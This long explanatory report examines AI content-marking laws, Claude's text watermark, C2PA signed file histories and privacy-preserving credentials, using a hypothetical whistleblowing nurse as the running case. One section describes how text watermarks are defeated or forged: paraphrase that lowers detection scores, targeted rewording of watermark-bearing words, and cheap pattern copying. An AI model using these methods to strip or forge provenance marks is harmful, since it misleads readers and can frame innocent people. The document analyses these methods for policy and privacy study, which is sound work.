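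India's synthetic media rules have been in force since February 20, 2026. Bar and Bench reports that they exclude good-faith translation and transcription, as long as the result isn't misleading. WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) criticises the required identifier for pointing to a platform without recording what the AI did. The rules don't limit the personal data in a mark or forbid linking identifiers to accounts. They also prohibit removing the metadata.

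India's rules also allow a platform to identify a user who broke them to a private person who claims to be a victim. Disclosure must follow "applicable law", but WITNESS found no requirement to warn the user first and no process for contesting the decision. A politician shown in an unflattering satirical video might try to use this provision without going to court. Of the four sets of rules, India's give private complainants the most direct way to learn a user's identity, and it doesn't depend on the hidden mark.

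### Claude's watermark in practice

In response to the European rules, Anthropic signed the code and adds a watermark to all text that supported Claude models generate. It does this worldwide, including for customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The supported models now include many released before the law applied. Supported image files also receive Content Credentials, signed metadata that records how a file was made.

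The EU can't require Anthropic to mark text for a user in Singapore, but United Nations University suggests that maintaining one worldwide system is cheaper than adding a separate one for Europe. If so, a writer in a country with neither a labelling law nor European data protection still gets a European watermark.

Anyone can check a file for Claude's Content Credentials, but Anthropic offers the text detector in a private preview to eligible organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some businesses can use it to check their own output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

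Keeping the detector from the public makes the watermark harder to attack, since an attacker can't keep editing a text and checking it until the detector no longer recognises it. It also stops an angry employer from using the detector. But the police can use it, and in some countries they are the people a dissident most needs to avoid. The risk to dissidents depends largely on which countries' agencies Anthropic accepts.

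Anthropic warns that a positive result doesn't establish authorship, since people often use Claude to proofread or translate. A negative result shows even less, because the text could be short, heavily edited or the work of another model.

### How marks get lost or forged

Editing can defeat detection by lowering the z-score. Suppose someone replaces half the words in the 200-word passage, and the new words are favoured only by chance. The expected count of favoured words falls from 90 to 70, and z falls from 6.5 to 3.3, below the threshold of 4. In practice z would fall further, because each replaced word also changes the list for the word after it. By the same calculation, an 800-word passage with half its words replaced would have a z of 6.5.

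Kirchenbauer's group found roughly the same in a later experiment. After people paraphrased watermarked text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise it, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. Light editing therefore hides the watermark much better in a short post than in a long report.

Deliberate attacks can remove or forge a watermark. United Nations University describes a technique presented in 2025 that finds the words most likely to carry the watermark and rewrites only those. Earlier, researchers at ETH Zurich queried a watermarked model until they could copy its watermark pattern. For less than $50, they could remove the mark from AI text or forge it on human text, with a success rate above 80%.

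These tests used published schemes, so they don't establish how well Claude's watermark would hold up, but they show why a court or employer shouldn't treat a positive result as proof. Forgery would be more serious if marks identified users, because it could make an innocent person appear to be the author. An attacker would presumably need text marked for that person's account, which would be harder to collect than text from a public model.

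An operator can also download an open model and run it without a watermark, which is easier than any of these attacks. California's upcoming requirement for hosting sites may make such models harder to find, but it won't affect copies people already have, and it doesn't cover text. Watermarks are therefore most likely to catch careless operators and people who use a mainstream chatbot and have no reason to hide it.

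### What labels do to readers

A hidden mark informs readers only if a platform turns it into a label. In 2025, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, made 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight platforms the same year, and only YouTube disclosed that it wasn't real. Both tests predate the European and Californian duties, so they show how poorly voluntary labelling worked but not how well platforms comply now.

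Labeling a message as AI-written may not make it less persuasive, even if everyone notices the label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was.

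Labels seem to affect trust in news. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. When headlines were labelled as AI-generated, participants rated them as less accurate and were less willing to share them. This happened whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had actually written them. Labelling a headline as false had three times as large an effect.

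These results may differ because of the type of message. Readers can weigh a policy argument for themselves, but they usually can't check a factual report and have to rely on its source. If so, labels would do little to stop the operator's agents from winning arguments on the town forum, but would do more to discredit a true account of falsified hospital records.

Altay and Gilardi traced the distrust to readers' assumption that AI had produced the whole story without human supervision. More precise labels might reduce it. Freshfields reports that the EU has designed separate icons for fully AI-generated and AI-modified content, and that versions with an explicit word such as "modified" were clearer and easier to notice in user tests. But the icons are voluntary, and a watermark doesn't measure how much of the work AI did.

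### The nurse's translated report

The four sets of rules would treat the nurse's translated post as follows:

| Rules | Effect on the nurse's post |
|---|---|
| European Union | Exempt from the marking duty, because the guidelines list AI translation as a minor alteration. A private individual also has no duty to add a visible label |
| California | Not covered, because the duties don't apply to text |
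| China | No exemption for translation in the measures, so the nurse may have to declare it and the platform may label it |
| India | Not covered, because the rules apply only to audio and visual content |

Only China's rules are likely to require a label on the report. But if the nurse used Claude, the translation carries a watermark anyway, because Anthropic marks all text from supported models, including translations. The European exemption means the provider doesn't have to mark the nurse's text, but it doesn't give the nurse a right to an unmarked copy.

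The hospital's managers probably can't use the text detector today, but a journalist or fact-checker could, and might report the result. The managers could then call the post "AI-generated". That would be roughly accurate about the English wording but badly misleading about the allegations, because a reader couldn't tell from the watermark whether AI had made up the allegations or only worded them.

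The nurse could explain that AI only translated the report. That would probably reassure readers, but it would also make the nurse easier to identify, because it would reveal that the nurse's first language isn't the language of the post. If five of the 40 people with access to the records fit that description, the managers' list shrinks to five.

The police could learn more from a positive result, because they would then know to send their legal demand to Anthropic. The watermark would have helped them find the nurse even though it contained no information about the nurse.

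The nurse could avoid both the watermark and the provider's record by running an open model on their own computer. They could also rewrite the translation by hand until the watermark was too weak to detect, but each change would bring back some of the personal writing style that the translation had hidden.

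## Signed file histories and the people they expose

The nurse might attach a photograph of a falsified record to make the post more convincing. Some phones would add Content Credentials, a signed history of the file. Unlike a text watermark, this history can lead investigators to a camera, an editing program or a person, even when nobody used AI.

### From the camera to the viewer

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the standard for these records, which it calls *manifests*. C2PA (2025) describes the parts of a manifest, and for the nurse's photograph they would work as follows:

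1. When the nurse takes the picture, the phone writes a set of *assertions*, which are statements about the file. They might give details of the camera and include a thumbnail. The standard defines 20 types and lets companies add their own.
2. The phone calculates a *hash*, a short code derived from the file's data, and stores it in another assertion. Changing a single pixel would produce a different hash.
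3. The phone gathers the assertions into a *claim* and signs it with a private key. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the holder of that key.
4. The phone can ask a time-stamp authority to confirm that the file existed at that moment, and ask the certificate authority to confirm that the certificate is still good. An offline phone can do both later.
5. If the nurse crops the picture, the editing program adds a second manifest, which describes the edit and refers to the original as an *ingredient*. In an AI-generated image, the user's prompt can be an ingredient.
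6. A reader's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate authority on C2PA's trust list.

Only two assertions are compulsory. One holds the hash and the other lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and neither needs to include a name. Optional assertions can still reveal identifying details. If the nurse cropped a colleague's face out of the picture, for example, a thumbnail in the first manifest might still show it.

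### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, and that the signer held a certificate from an authority on the list. But the nurse could photograph a forged hospital record, or a screen displaying one, and the signature would still be valid. C2PA acknowledges that Content Credentials don't indicate whether content is true.

The signature does not have to identify a person. According to C2PA's security guidance, the core standard has dealt with the devices and software that sign files, instead of the people who use them, since version 2.0 was published in January 2024. A separate identity assertion can add a name or pseudonym.

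Apple (2026), which has built a competing system, objects that C2PA software attaches its record after capture. A compromised program anywhere in the chain of edits could therefore falsify the history without a viewer noticing. The signature check also ignores watermarks, so a picture could carry an AI generator's watermark and a valid C2PA record that gives a different origin.

A viewer learns even less from a missing manifest. Castellanos and Santos (2026) note in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* that most content still has no manifest.

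### Names added by default

Castellanos was also the lead author of *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which the human rights organisation WITNESS launched on July 8, 2026. WITNESS belongs to C2PA and supports signed file histories, so the report is criticism from an ally. About thirty experts reviewed it, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026).

The report uses seven scenarios that WITNESS constructed to show how Content Credentials could expose people. None is a recorded incident, and Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), which quotes the report at length, calls them fictional. The scenarios can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

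In one scenario, a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her international distributors require it. During installation, she enters her name, email address and country. The program uses an identity extension to the standard to add her account details to every file she exports. She could turn this off, but the option is in an advanced settings panel she has never opened, and its description makes sense only to someone who knows the C2PA specifications.

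This causes no trouble for most of a year, because her name belongs on her own films. Then she happens to film managers confronting workers who are trying to organise. She exports the clip and sends it to a press freedom organisation abroad without giving her name, but the file still contains it.

The file exposed the filmmaker's identity without her deciding to reveal it, and without anyone having to break encryption or obtain a subpoena. The organisation could delete her name before publishing the clip, but by then its staff and anyone who had intercepted the file could have read it. The same default would have been harmless, and even useful, to a photographer who wanted credit.

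### Laws that require a name

A government could also make identity a condition of publishing. WITNESS gives the example of a law requiring journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. The standard could support this without changes because it already allows identity assertions for legitimate purposes. WITNESS thinks the more likely danger in the near term may be a well-meaning regulator who requires C2PA without understanding its effects.

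Such a law would resemble South Korea's real-name rule, except that the name could be stored in every copy of a file instead of staying in a site's database. None of the current European, Californian, Chinese or Indian marking rules goes that far, but governments could use the system this way.

### Patterns and rare tools

An investigator can identify someone by combining several manifests, even if none of them contains a name. Suppose an activist publishes three photographs whose manifests give the time and place of capture, and the police have location records from mobile phones. To use invented numbers, if 10,000 phones were nearby when the first photograph was taken, one in 20 of those was also nearby for the second, and one in 20 of that smaller group was nearby for the third, 25 phones match all three.

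The police can do this only if they know that one person took all three photographs. If the activist used the same certificate for all three, it would show this even without containing a name. WITNESS describes a state that collects manifests from an online store and uses them to map an activist photographer's movements over months, even if no single file is sensitive.

The software's signature can also be a clue. In another constructed scenario, a human rights organisation documents war crimes. In safer regions, it signs its footage with its name, which gives the footage credibility with tribunals. In the conflict zone, it leaves its name out to protect its staff but uses the same software.

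The footage goes to an international monitoring body and enters a semi-public record. A hostile state then finds the software's signature in the manifest and searches for it in a service that indexes manifests from across the web. The same signature appears throughout the organisation's public archive, and the state already knows the organisation works in the area.

This match doesn't prove who filmed the footage, and how much it narrows the search depends on how many others use the software. It hardly helps if 100,000 people in the region do, but if only three organisations do, there are three suspects. That may be enough for a state willing to detain people on suspicion. The organisation could have used a more common program in the conflict zone, but someone would have had to realise that signing footage in a safe country could endanger colleagues elsewhere.

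### Logs from signing and checking

A third party can also learn about a file without reading its manifest. When a phone requests a time-stamp or checks its certificate, the server can record the phone's network address and the time. Time-stamps normally contain a serial number, so an authority that kept its logs could match a published photograph to the address that requested the stamp, even if it hadn't seen the picture when it issued the stamp. If the nurse signed the photograph at home, that address could lead to the nurse's name.

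People who check files can leave similar records. Some software may contact an outside server during a check, and the server can then log who looked at which file, when and roughly where. A reporter who checks an unpublished photograph could reveal to the server's operator that the newspaper has it. WITNESS says the C2PA specifications don't require software to tell people about these connections, ask for consent or let them refuse.

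The standard partly solves this by letting signing software fetch the certificate's status and store it in the manifest, so readers don't have to request it. This protects readers, but the creator has to contact the certificate authority instead.

### The search for a recorded case

C2PA's own harms assessment (2024) doesn't cite any case in which Content Credentials exposed someone. Its examples involve other kinds of data, such as location metadata that activists released by accident and records from the dating app Grindr that revealed who used it. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* (2025), a conference talk, reported substantial weaknesses in how newsrooms use the standard, but these don't show that anyone has been exposed.

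Ordinary, unsigned photo metadata has exposed people. In December 2012, the magazine Vice published a picture of John McAfee, a software entrepreneur who was hiding from the Belizean police. Location data in the file showed that he was in Guatemala, and the authorities there arrested him within days.

The lack of a known case of Content Credentials exposing someone is therefore only mildly reassuring. Few files carry them so far, and an investigator who used them to identify a source would have no reason to announce it. Without known cases, nobody can yet estimate how often this happens.

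C2PA has rated the risks by judgment. A taskforce consulted experts within the coalition and drew on WITNESS's work. Four of its ratings bear on anonymous speakers:

| Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Laws force journalists to identify themselves, or authorities misuse stored manifests | High | Moderate |
| Accidental disclosure reduces people's anonymity | High | High |
| States track dissidents through stores of manifests | High | Low to moderate |
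| Companies or others track people who view files | Moderate | High |

These ratings date from June 2024, before the European marking rules applied. The coalition considered accidents more likely than deliberate persecution, which fits the filmmaker's story better than the story from the conflict zone.

### Whether the safeguards hold

C2PA's main defence is that its standard doesn't require anyone to reveal their identity. In a companion document on safeguards, C2PA (2024) says that using the standard is optional and that no step requires sensitive information. Since version 2.0, the assertions that C2PA controls cannot include explicit personal information. People can sign anonymously or under a pseudonym, work offline and *redact* assertions, which removes them but leaves a record of the removal. Nobody has to store manifests online or let the public search them.

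The filmmaker's name could still end up in the file despite all these safeguards. It entered through an extension, and C2PA's ban on personal information covers only its own assertions. Using the software was optional in theory, but her distributors insisted on it. She could have redacted her name, but she didn't know it was there.

C2PA advises companies to let creators choose what to include and preview it before signing. That would probably have saved the filmmaker, but it is only advice. Products in the coalition's conformance programme must meet the specification, a certificate policy and security requirements. C2PA's description of the programme doesn't list the privacy guidance among these. World Privacy Forum, an American research group, warned in 2025 that companies could override the guidance.

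Laws can weaken the safeguards further. California's coming default means cameras and phones will mark files unless people opt out, and India's ban on removing required metadata limits what people can redact. C2PA mainly proposes to counter laws that force journalists to identify themselves by lobbying governments and encouraging other ways to hold companies to its principles. An industry group may not be able to do much more, but lobbying doesn't reliably protect dissidents.

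### Removing the record

The simplest technical fix is to keep identity fields separate from the rest of the manifest and leave them off by default. The filmmaker could then sign her finished films by name and export the clip without her name. This wouldn't have helped the human rights organisation, which had already left its name out.

A source can instead delete the whole manifest before sending a file, but this removes the proof that the file is unaltered. As Content Credentials become more common, viewers may also start to distrust files without them. C2PA rated that harm high in both severity and likelihood.

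Redaction preserves more of the proof, but a creator can't redact the list of actions without invalidating the manifest or making a new claim. An older copy of the manifest may also survive in an online store. The standard allows *soft bindings*, which are watermarks or fingerprints that let software recognise a picture and find its missing manifest. These help when a platform strips metadata by accident, but C2PA acknowledges that they could also reattach details that a creator deliberately deleted.

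A newsroom could remove the manifest for a source. The nurse could send the original through SecureDrop, and a journalist could check its signature on an offline computer, using a trust list downloaded earlier. Checking offline would keep outsiders from learning about the photograph before publication, though it could miss a very recent revocation of the certificate. The newspaper would then publish a copy without the nurse's manifest, signed with its own key. Readers would have to trust the newspaper's word about the original, and the newspaper would hold a file that might identify the nurse.

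An organisation can also share one signing key among its staff, so that a signature identifies the organisation but not the individual. This works well for a large news agency in a safe country, but it would be dangerous for the conflict-zone organisation, which needed to hide its name. If someone stole the key, the organisation might also have to revoke it for everyone.

### What a news photographer could prove

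*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) compares four ways to sign a file with more privacy. One example is a photographer who documents human rights abuses for a news agency. The photographer wants to prove a connection to the agency without giving a name, and the agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer, in case a government orders it to.

The table applies Paquin's four methods and the shared key to that photographer, assuming that the agency issues the certificates and credentials.

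| Method | What the photographer can prove | Who could still trace or link the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared agency key | The agency signed the photograph | The agency, if it records who used the key |
| Pseudonymous certificate | The same key signed several photographs, but not that its owner works for the agency | Anyone can link the photographs to each other |
| One-use certificates | The agency vouched for the signer of each photograph | The agency can recognise every certificate it issued |
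| Unlinkable signatures | The signer belongs to the agency, with other details hidden | Neither the public nor the agency, from the signature alone |
| Zero-knowledge proof added after signing | A signer with a valid certificate from the agency signed the photograph, and nobody has changed it since | Neither the public nor the agency, from the published copy alone |

With a pseudonymous certificate, photographers vouch for themselves. C2PA's trust list wouldn't include the certificate, so readers would have to get it elsewhere, such as from the photographer's website. Such a certificate suits an artist who wants to build a reputation under an invented name, but it doesn't help someone who needs to prove that they work for an agency.

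Google's Pixel 10 phone already uses a new certificate for each signature, which stops the public from linking two pictures to the same phone. A photographer who took 300 pictures would need 300 certificates, and the issuer could recognise all of them. If a court ordered the issuer to say who had received a particular certificate, the issuer could find the answer in its records.

The last two methods remove that possibility by cryptographically proving a fact about the signer without showing the certificate. Paquin has built prototypes of both, the first with a demonstration issuer and a toy credential. Unlinkable signatures would need a change to the C2PA standard. The zero-knowledge method works with today's certificates, but current viewing software would have to be modified to read the result. The photographer would also have to protect the original, which still has an ordinary, traceable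 signature.

A developer can't get the same protection by adding a private credential to an ordinary manifest, because the standard still requires a conventional signature on the claim. Whoever issued the certificate used to sign it can recognise that certificate.

This privacy would make it harder for the agency to identify a dishonest photographer. If a photographer staged a scene and signed the picture using either of the last two methods, the agency could disown the picture, but the signature wouldn't show which photographer had lied. One-use certificates would let the agency identify and dismiss the photographer, but a hostile government would want to use the same ability to trace photographers.

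Even perfect cryptography can't make a small group of suspects larger. If the agency had only two photographers in the city that day, proof that one of its photographers took the picture would narrow the candidates to those two, and the camera angle might rule out one.

### A signature that millions could share

Apple's system, Reference Image, avoids this problem by proving only that the user belongs to a large group of phone owners. Apple introduced it in September 2026 on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. When the user turns on a special mode, the camera sensor signs the raw picture before other software can alter it. If the user later wants a shareable version, the phone sends the signed data to Apple's servers, which check it, process the picture and sign the result.

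Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that every finished picture carries the same Apple signature. Apple says that outsiders can't tell whether two pictures came from the same phone, and that even Apple can't see the pictures during processing. Apple can revoke a fraudulent picture without revealing who took it. Gregory, who works at WITNESS, welcomes the decision not to link trust in a picture to the photographer's identity.

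Apple's system covers photographs, while the conflict-zone organisation was filming video. If the organisation could use the system, its footage would no longer carry a rare signature, but the organisation would have to trust Apple. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that software developers questioned how far the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud, and what the signature proves if someone photographs a screen.

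The Reference Image can also expose the people in it, because it shows what the sensor captured, including anything the photographer later removes from the ordinary version. A photographer who blurs a witness's face can publish the blurred picture safely, but sharing the Reference Image to prove that the scene was real would reveal the witness.

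## Selective disclosure credentials

Readers would probably trust the nurse's post more if they knew that the account belonged to a registered nurse. The nurse could show the forum this with a credential, which is a digitally signed statement about its holder. If the credential allowed *selective disclosure*, the nurse could show one fact from it and withhold the rest. The forum could then display that fact beside the pseudonym without learning the nurse's name.

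Suppose the national nursing register issues the nurse a credential that lists name, date of birth, registration number, profession and hospital. The forum needs only the profession. Several methods can hide the other four facts, but they differ in what else they reveal, especially if the register and the forum compare their records.

### Salted hashes

Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, in *RFC 9901*, define SD-JWT, an internet standard from November 2025. The nurse's credential would work like this:

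1. The register combines each fact with a *salt*, a long random value, and hashes the result into a short code.
2. It puts the five codes into a document in shuffled order, adds plain details such as an expiry date, and signs the document.
3. The nurse's phone stores the signed document, along with the five facts and their salts.
4. When the forum asks for the nurse's profession, the phone sends the whole signed document but only that one fact and its salt.
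5. The forum hashes the fact and salt, finds the matching code in the document and checks the register's signature.

The forum ends up with one fact and four codes it can't interpret. The salts prevent it from guessing the hidden facts. A century has only about 36,500 birth dates, so without salts the forum could hash them all in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. The register can also add decoy codes to hide how many facts the credential contains.

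An optional step called key binding stops a thief from using a copied credential. The register includes a public key in the document, and the phone proves it holds the matching private key by signing a fresh value from the forum.

Mobile documents, or *mdocs*, also use salted hashes. The format comes from an international standard for driving licences on phones.

The nurse's visits can still be linked even when four facts are withheld, because the phone sends the same signed document every time and the signature works like a serial number. Suppose the nurse also uses the credential to show their name on a job site. If the two sites compare records, or hackers publish both databases, the matching signature connects the name to the forum account. Fett and colleagues warn that this works even if the user has disclosed no facts, and that users may not expect it.

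The issuer's name can also reveal something about the holder. For example, a vaccine credential from a drug rehabilitation centre suggests that its holder has been a patient there. If the nurse's hospital had issued the credential instead of the national register, the forum would learn where the nurse works even if the nurse chose not to disclose it.

### Single-use copies

To prevent sites from linking visits, the register can issue a batch of copies of the credential with the same facts but different salts, keys and signatures. The phone uses a new copy for each visit. The register also has to round or randomise the times in the copies, because sites could use an unusual issue time to link them.

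As with one-use certificates for photographs, the issuer can still recognise every copy. Suppose the register issues 30 copies to each of 700,000 nurses and records which nurse received each signature. At 64 bytes each, the 21 million signatures would take up about 1.3 gigabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary phone. If the forum handed over the signature it received, the register could look up the nurse.

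Fett and colleagues say that no method built on salted hashes can prevent this, because the site always receives something the issuer signed. Their standard advises issuers and sites not to keep credentials after using them, but the nurse cannot check whether they comply. A government that issues credentials could also order sites to report the ones they receive. The hospital's lawyers would need records from both the forum and the register, which is harder than getting them from one organisation but may not be hard enough to protect the nurse.

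### Blind signatures and Privacy Pass

A blind signature removes this risk because the issuer never sees what it signs. The cryptographer David Chaum invented the technique in the early 1980s for digital payments.

The issuer publishes n = 55 and e = 3, and keeps d = 27 secret. Every result is the remainder after division by 55. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the power 27, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it, which should give the original number.

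1. The nurse's phone picks a message, 9, and a secret blinding factor, 2.
2. It cubes the blinding factor to get 8 and multiplies that by the message. The result is 72, which leaves a remainder of 17. It sends 17 to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks that the nurse is entitled to a signature, raises 17 to the power 27 and returns the result, 8.
4. The phone divides 8 by the blinding factor and gets 4, which is the signature on 9.
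5. The phone gives the forum 9 and 4. The forum cubes 4 to get 64, which leaves 9, so the signature is valid.

This works because raising a number to the power 27 reverses cubing. The issuer's calculation turns the cubed blinding factor back into 2, which the phone can then divide out.

The issuer saw 17 and 8, while the forum saw 9 and 4. Comparing these numbers doesn't help them, because the issuer's record fits another message equally well. If the phone had chosen the message 13 and the blinding factor 9, the issuer would also have received 17 and returned 8, but the final signature would have been 7.

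Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, since anyone can factor 55 into 5 × 11 and work out the secret 27. They also hash the message before signing it. Otherwise, someone could multiply the signatures on two messages to get a valid signature on a third.

An issuer can't vouch for the contents of a message it can't see. The meaning has to come from the key instead, so the register might use one key only for registered nurses and another only for midwives. This works for a single yes-or-no fact but quickly becomes unwieldy for a credential with many facts.

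Privacy Pass, a set of internet standards, uses blind signatures to make web tokens. Porcelli describes the process:

1. The browser satisfies the issuer's test, sends it a set of blinded random values and stores the signatures that come back.
2. When the browser visits a site, the site replies with a challenge that names the issuers it accepts.
3. The browser repeats its request with one token, which consists of a random value and the issuer's signature on it.
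4. The site checks the signature with the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer, and rejects any token it has already seen.

Privacy Pass began as a way to spare Tor users repeated CAPTCHAs. Cloudflare and Apple have both deployed it. Their issuers grant tokens after confirming that someone solved a puzzle or has a genuine device, so the tokens don't prove that a person is present.

A dishonest issuer could sign the nurse's tokens with a key it uses for nobody else. The tokens would then identify the nurse, despite the blinding. Porcelli proposes a public list of keys, so that the browser accepts only signatures made with a key the issuer uses for everyone.

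A token that the browser collects in advance and stores works on any site that accepts the issuer, so a dishonest forum could take the nurse's token and use it elsewhere. The browser can avoid this by requesting a token for one site, but the issuer then learns when the visit took place, which could help it identify the nurse. Porcelli therefore makes stored tokens the default.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

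A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With this method, the nurse's phone keeps the signed credential and sends the forum only a proof that it holds one. The register signs all five facts in the normal way and can't recognise the proof later.

In the traditional form of such a proof, the site sends a series of unpredictable challenges, and the phone can keep answering them correctly only if the statement is true. Current systems derive the challenges from a hash, so the phone can send the whole proof in one message.

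In one approach, the issuer signs the whole list of facts with a BBS signature, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham. For each visit, the phone disguises the signature with fresh random numbers and proves that the signature behind the disguise is valid and covers a list that includes "nurse". The forum checks this proof against the register's public key. The proof takes up about 400 bytes for a credential with four hidden facts. However, issuers would have to adopt a new kind of signature, which the security chips in most phones don't support.

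Google's Longfellow system avoids that problem by working with the signatures already used in mobile documents. The phone runs a fixed program, called a circuit, and proves that its private input passes every check. The European Commission's *Operational, Security, Product, and Architecture Specifications* describe such a circuit for proving that someone is over 18:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
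| Private input, which stays on the phone | The signed proof of age |
| Public inputs, which the site also has | The issuer's public key, a record of the current session, the "over 18" statement and today's date |
| Conditions the circuit checks | The issuer's signature is valid, the document says "over 18", the phone holds the right private key and the document hasn't expired |

The site then checks the proof using the public inputs and the circuit's hash to confirm that the phone ran the approved program. Porcelli says a phone can produce the proof in under a second. Google's *Longfellow ZK System spec parameters* lists the settings that Google Wallet already uses.

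The main technical risk is a mistake in the circuit that lets someone prove a false statement. The European Commission's *Threat Model* for its age-verification system reports that three groups of outside experts reviewed Longfellow in 2025 and that its developers fixed the problems they found. This is reassuring, but Longfellow is still much newer than the ordinary signatures it checks.

The managers can still use the fact the nurse proves to narrow their search. If 25 of their 40 suspects are registered nurses, they can rule out the other 15.

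Unlinkability can also help the operator of the 500 fake residents. One adult's credential could produce a valid "over 18" proof for every account, and the forum couldn't tell that all 500 came from the same person. Stopping this requires a separate limit on how many accounts each person can open.

### Europe's age app and identity wallet

The European Union is introducing two systems that use these methods. Its age-verification app proves only a person's age, while the EU Digital Identity Wallet will hold a full state-issued identity credential and other documents. EU law requires every member state to offer its residents at least one free wallet by December 2026.

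To use the age app, a person proves their age to an issuer, for example through a national electronic identity, a bank or a passport scan. The issuer then sends the app a batch of mdocs that state whether the user is over 18. The mdocs may include other age thresholds, but the specifications forbid any other information. The European Commission recommends 30 single-use proofs per batch, valid for up to three months.

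That averages one proof every three days, so someone who visits many age-restricted sites could run out unless the sites remember the result. Zero-knowledge proofs solve this problem too, because the phone can safely use one signed document for many visits.

The two methods reveal different amounts:

| Who is looking | With a zero-knowledge proof | With a plain single-use proof |
|---|---|---|
| One site | Learns whether the user is over 18 | Learns this and who issued the proof |
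| Two sites comparing records | Can't link the user's visits through the proofs | Can't link them if the app uses each proof only once |
| The issuer alone | Knows who enrolled, but not where they use the proofs | Knows the same |
| The issuer and a site together | Can't match a proof to a person | Can match them if the issuer kept copies |

The issuer's identity usually reveals which country the user comes from. The European Commission says zero-knowledge proofs reduce this leak. However, its specifications list the issuer's public key among the values a site needs in order to check such a proof, so the site may still learn the country.

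The original specifications said apps "should" support zero-knowledge proofs, the strongest protection, but didn't require it. EFF objected that many of the privacy measures were only recommendations. According to the European Commission's later threat model, these proofs are now the preferred method, and apps must use them on any device that supports them. Sites must still accept plain proofs so that people with older phones can get access.

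For those people, privacy depends on the issuer not keeping copies. The European Commission accepts this risk because issuers are subject to audits and data protection law, and calls collusion "a legal and governance problem more than a technical one". That is reasonable for users who mainly fear a careless company, but audits and laws offer less protection to a dissident whose government supervises the issuer and could change the rules. The Commission also says it doesn't claim that the system protects people from states that can take over their phones with spyware.

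The available software has lagged behind the specifications. Yivi's *If the European Age Verification app launches today, it will be broken* reported that zero-knowledge proofs worked only in a demonstration version of the Android app, and that the official software for sites had no code to check them. Yivi makes a competing wallet, and its analysis quotes an earlier specification in which these proofs were still a planned experimental feature. However, the analysis drew on public code, and Barnett (2026) repeated the finding about the app in an August article for EFF, *Zero Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets*.

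Yivi says its wallet has offered zero-knowledge proofs since its earliest releases and that Dutch healthcare, government and education use it daily. If so, zero-knowledge proofs were ready for everyday use before the EU adopted them, although Yivi relies on a different kind of credential that issuers have to support.

In April 2026, the Commission urged all member states to make the age app available by the end of the year. The rollout had begun by August, according to Barnett. National apps can differ from the Commission's sample software, so users would have to check whether their country's app has zero-knowledge proofs switched on.

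The full identity wallet is further behind on privacy. Porcelli found that, as of October 2026, the Commission's sample wallet didn't enable Longfellow proofs. If a person shows the identity credential in the ordinary way, sites can link its uses unless the wallet has single-use copies. Even with those copies, an issuer working with a site can identify the holder. The published Longfellow circuit also requires the user to disclose at least one fact, so they can't yet prove only that they have a valid identity credential.

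Even the age app's plain proofs reveal much less than many existing age checks. In the American states that require such checks, Porcelli reports, one company serves more than 60% of the sites that verify users. It often collects a photo of the user's face, a government ID and the name of the site they want to visit.

### EFF's objections

EFF accepted in July 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs can reduce how much people reveal, but argued that they leave several problems unsolved. One is that a site can ask for too much. The nurse might be able to prove their profession without giving a name, but the forum could still require a name to post. It could also ask for proof repeatedly.

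Better design can partly address this. The age app can't reveal a name because its proofs don't contain one. The full wallet needs other safeguards, since it holds much more information. From December 24, 2026, sites will have to register before requesting data from it, which should make excessive requests easier to trace and punish.

The age app has no such register, and any site can ask for proof of age. The Commission accepted this risk because a dishonest site would learn only a yes-or-no answer and the user must approve each request. But approval gives little protection to someone who needs the service and has no alternative. The law therefore has to set most of the limits on what sites may demand and how often.

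EFF also points out that a proof doesn't hide the user's IP address or device details. The forum could record the nurse's home IP address alongside even a perfect zero-knowledge proof. Tor can hide the address, and Privacy Pass tokens work over Tor because they contain no network information. But the site still has to accept Tor users, and the browser has to avoid revealing other identifying details.

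Another objection is that these systems can exclude people who can't get identity documents, or whose documents have expired or contain mistakes, because a proof requires a valid credential. The European Commission says people without documents should have other options, such as enrolling in person or getting help from staff, but member states decide which methods to offer. These options could reduce exclusion, but they wouldn't help someone who lacks a suitable phone or has reason to avoid officials, so a site would need to offer another way in. Brave's *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification* also warns of exclusion, and of the control that central issuers gain over access.

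Barnett's further claim that issuers could track every use of a credential is too broad. In both Privacy Pass and the EU's age app, the site checks a proof without contacting the issuer, and a zero-knowledge proof contains nothing that the issuer could recognise later. The criticism applies to systems in which sites contact the issuer at each check. It also applies to the age app's plain proofs, if an issuer keeps copies and a site cooperates.

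The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, replied to EFF and blamed poor implementation rather than the underlying technology. It recommends regular outside audits against international standards. Audits could catch an issuer that secretly keeps copies, or an app that ships with its privacy features switched off. They would be less useful if a government had ordered the issuer to keep the copies.

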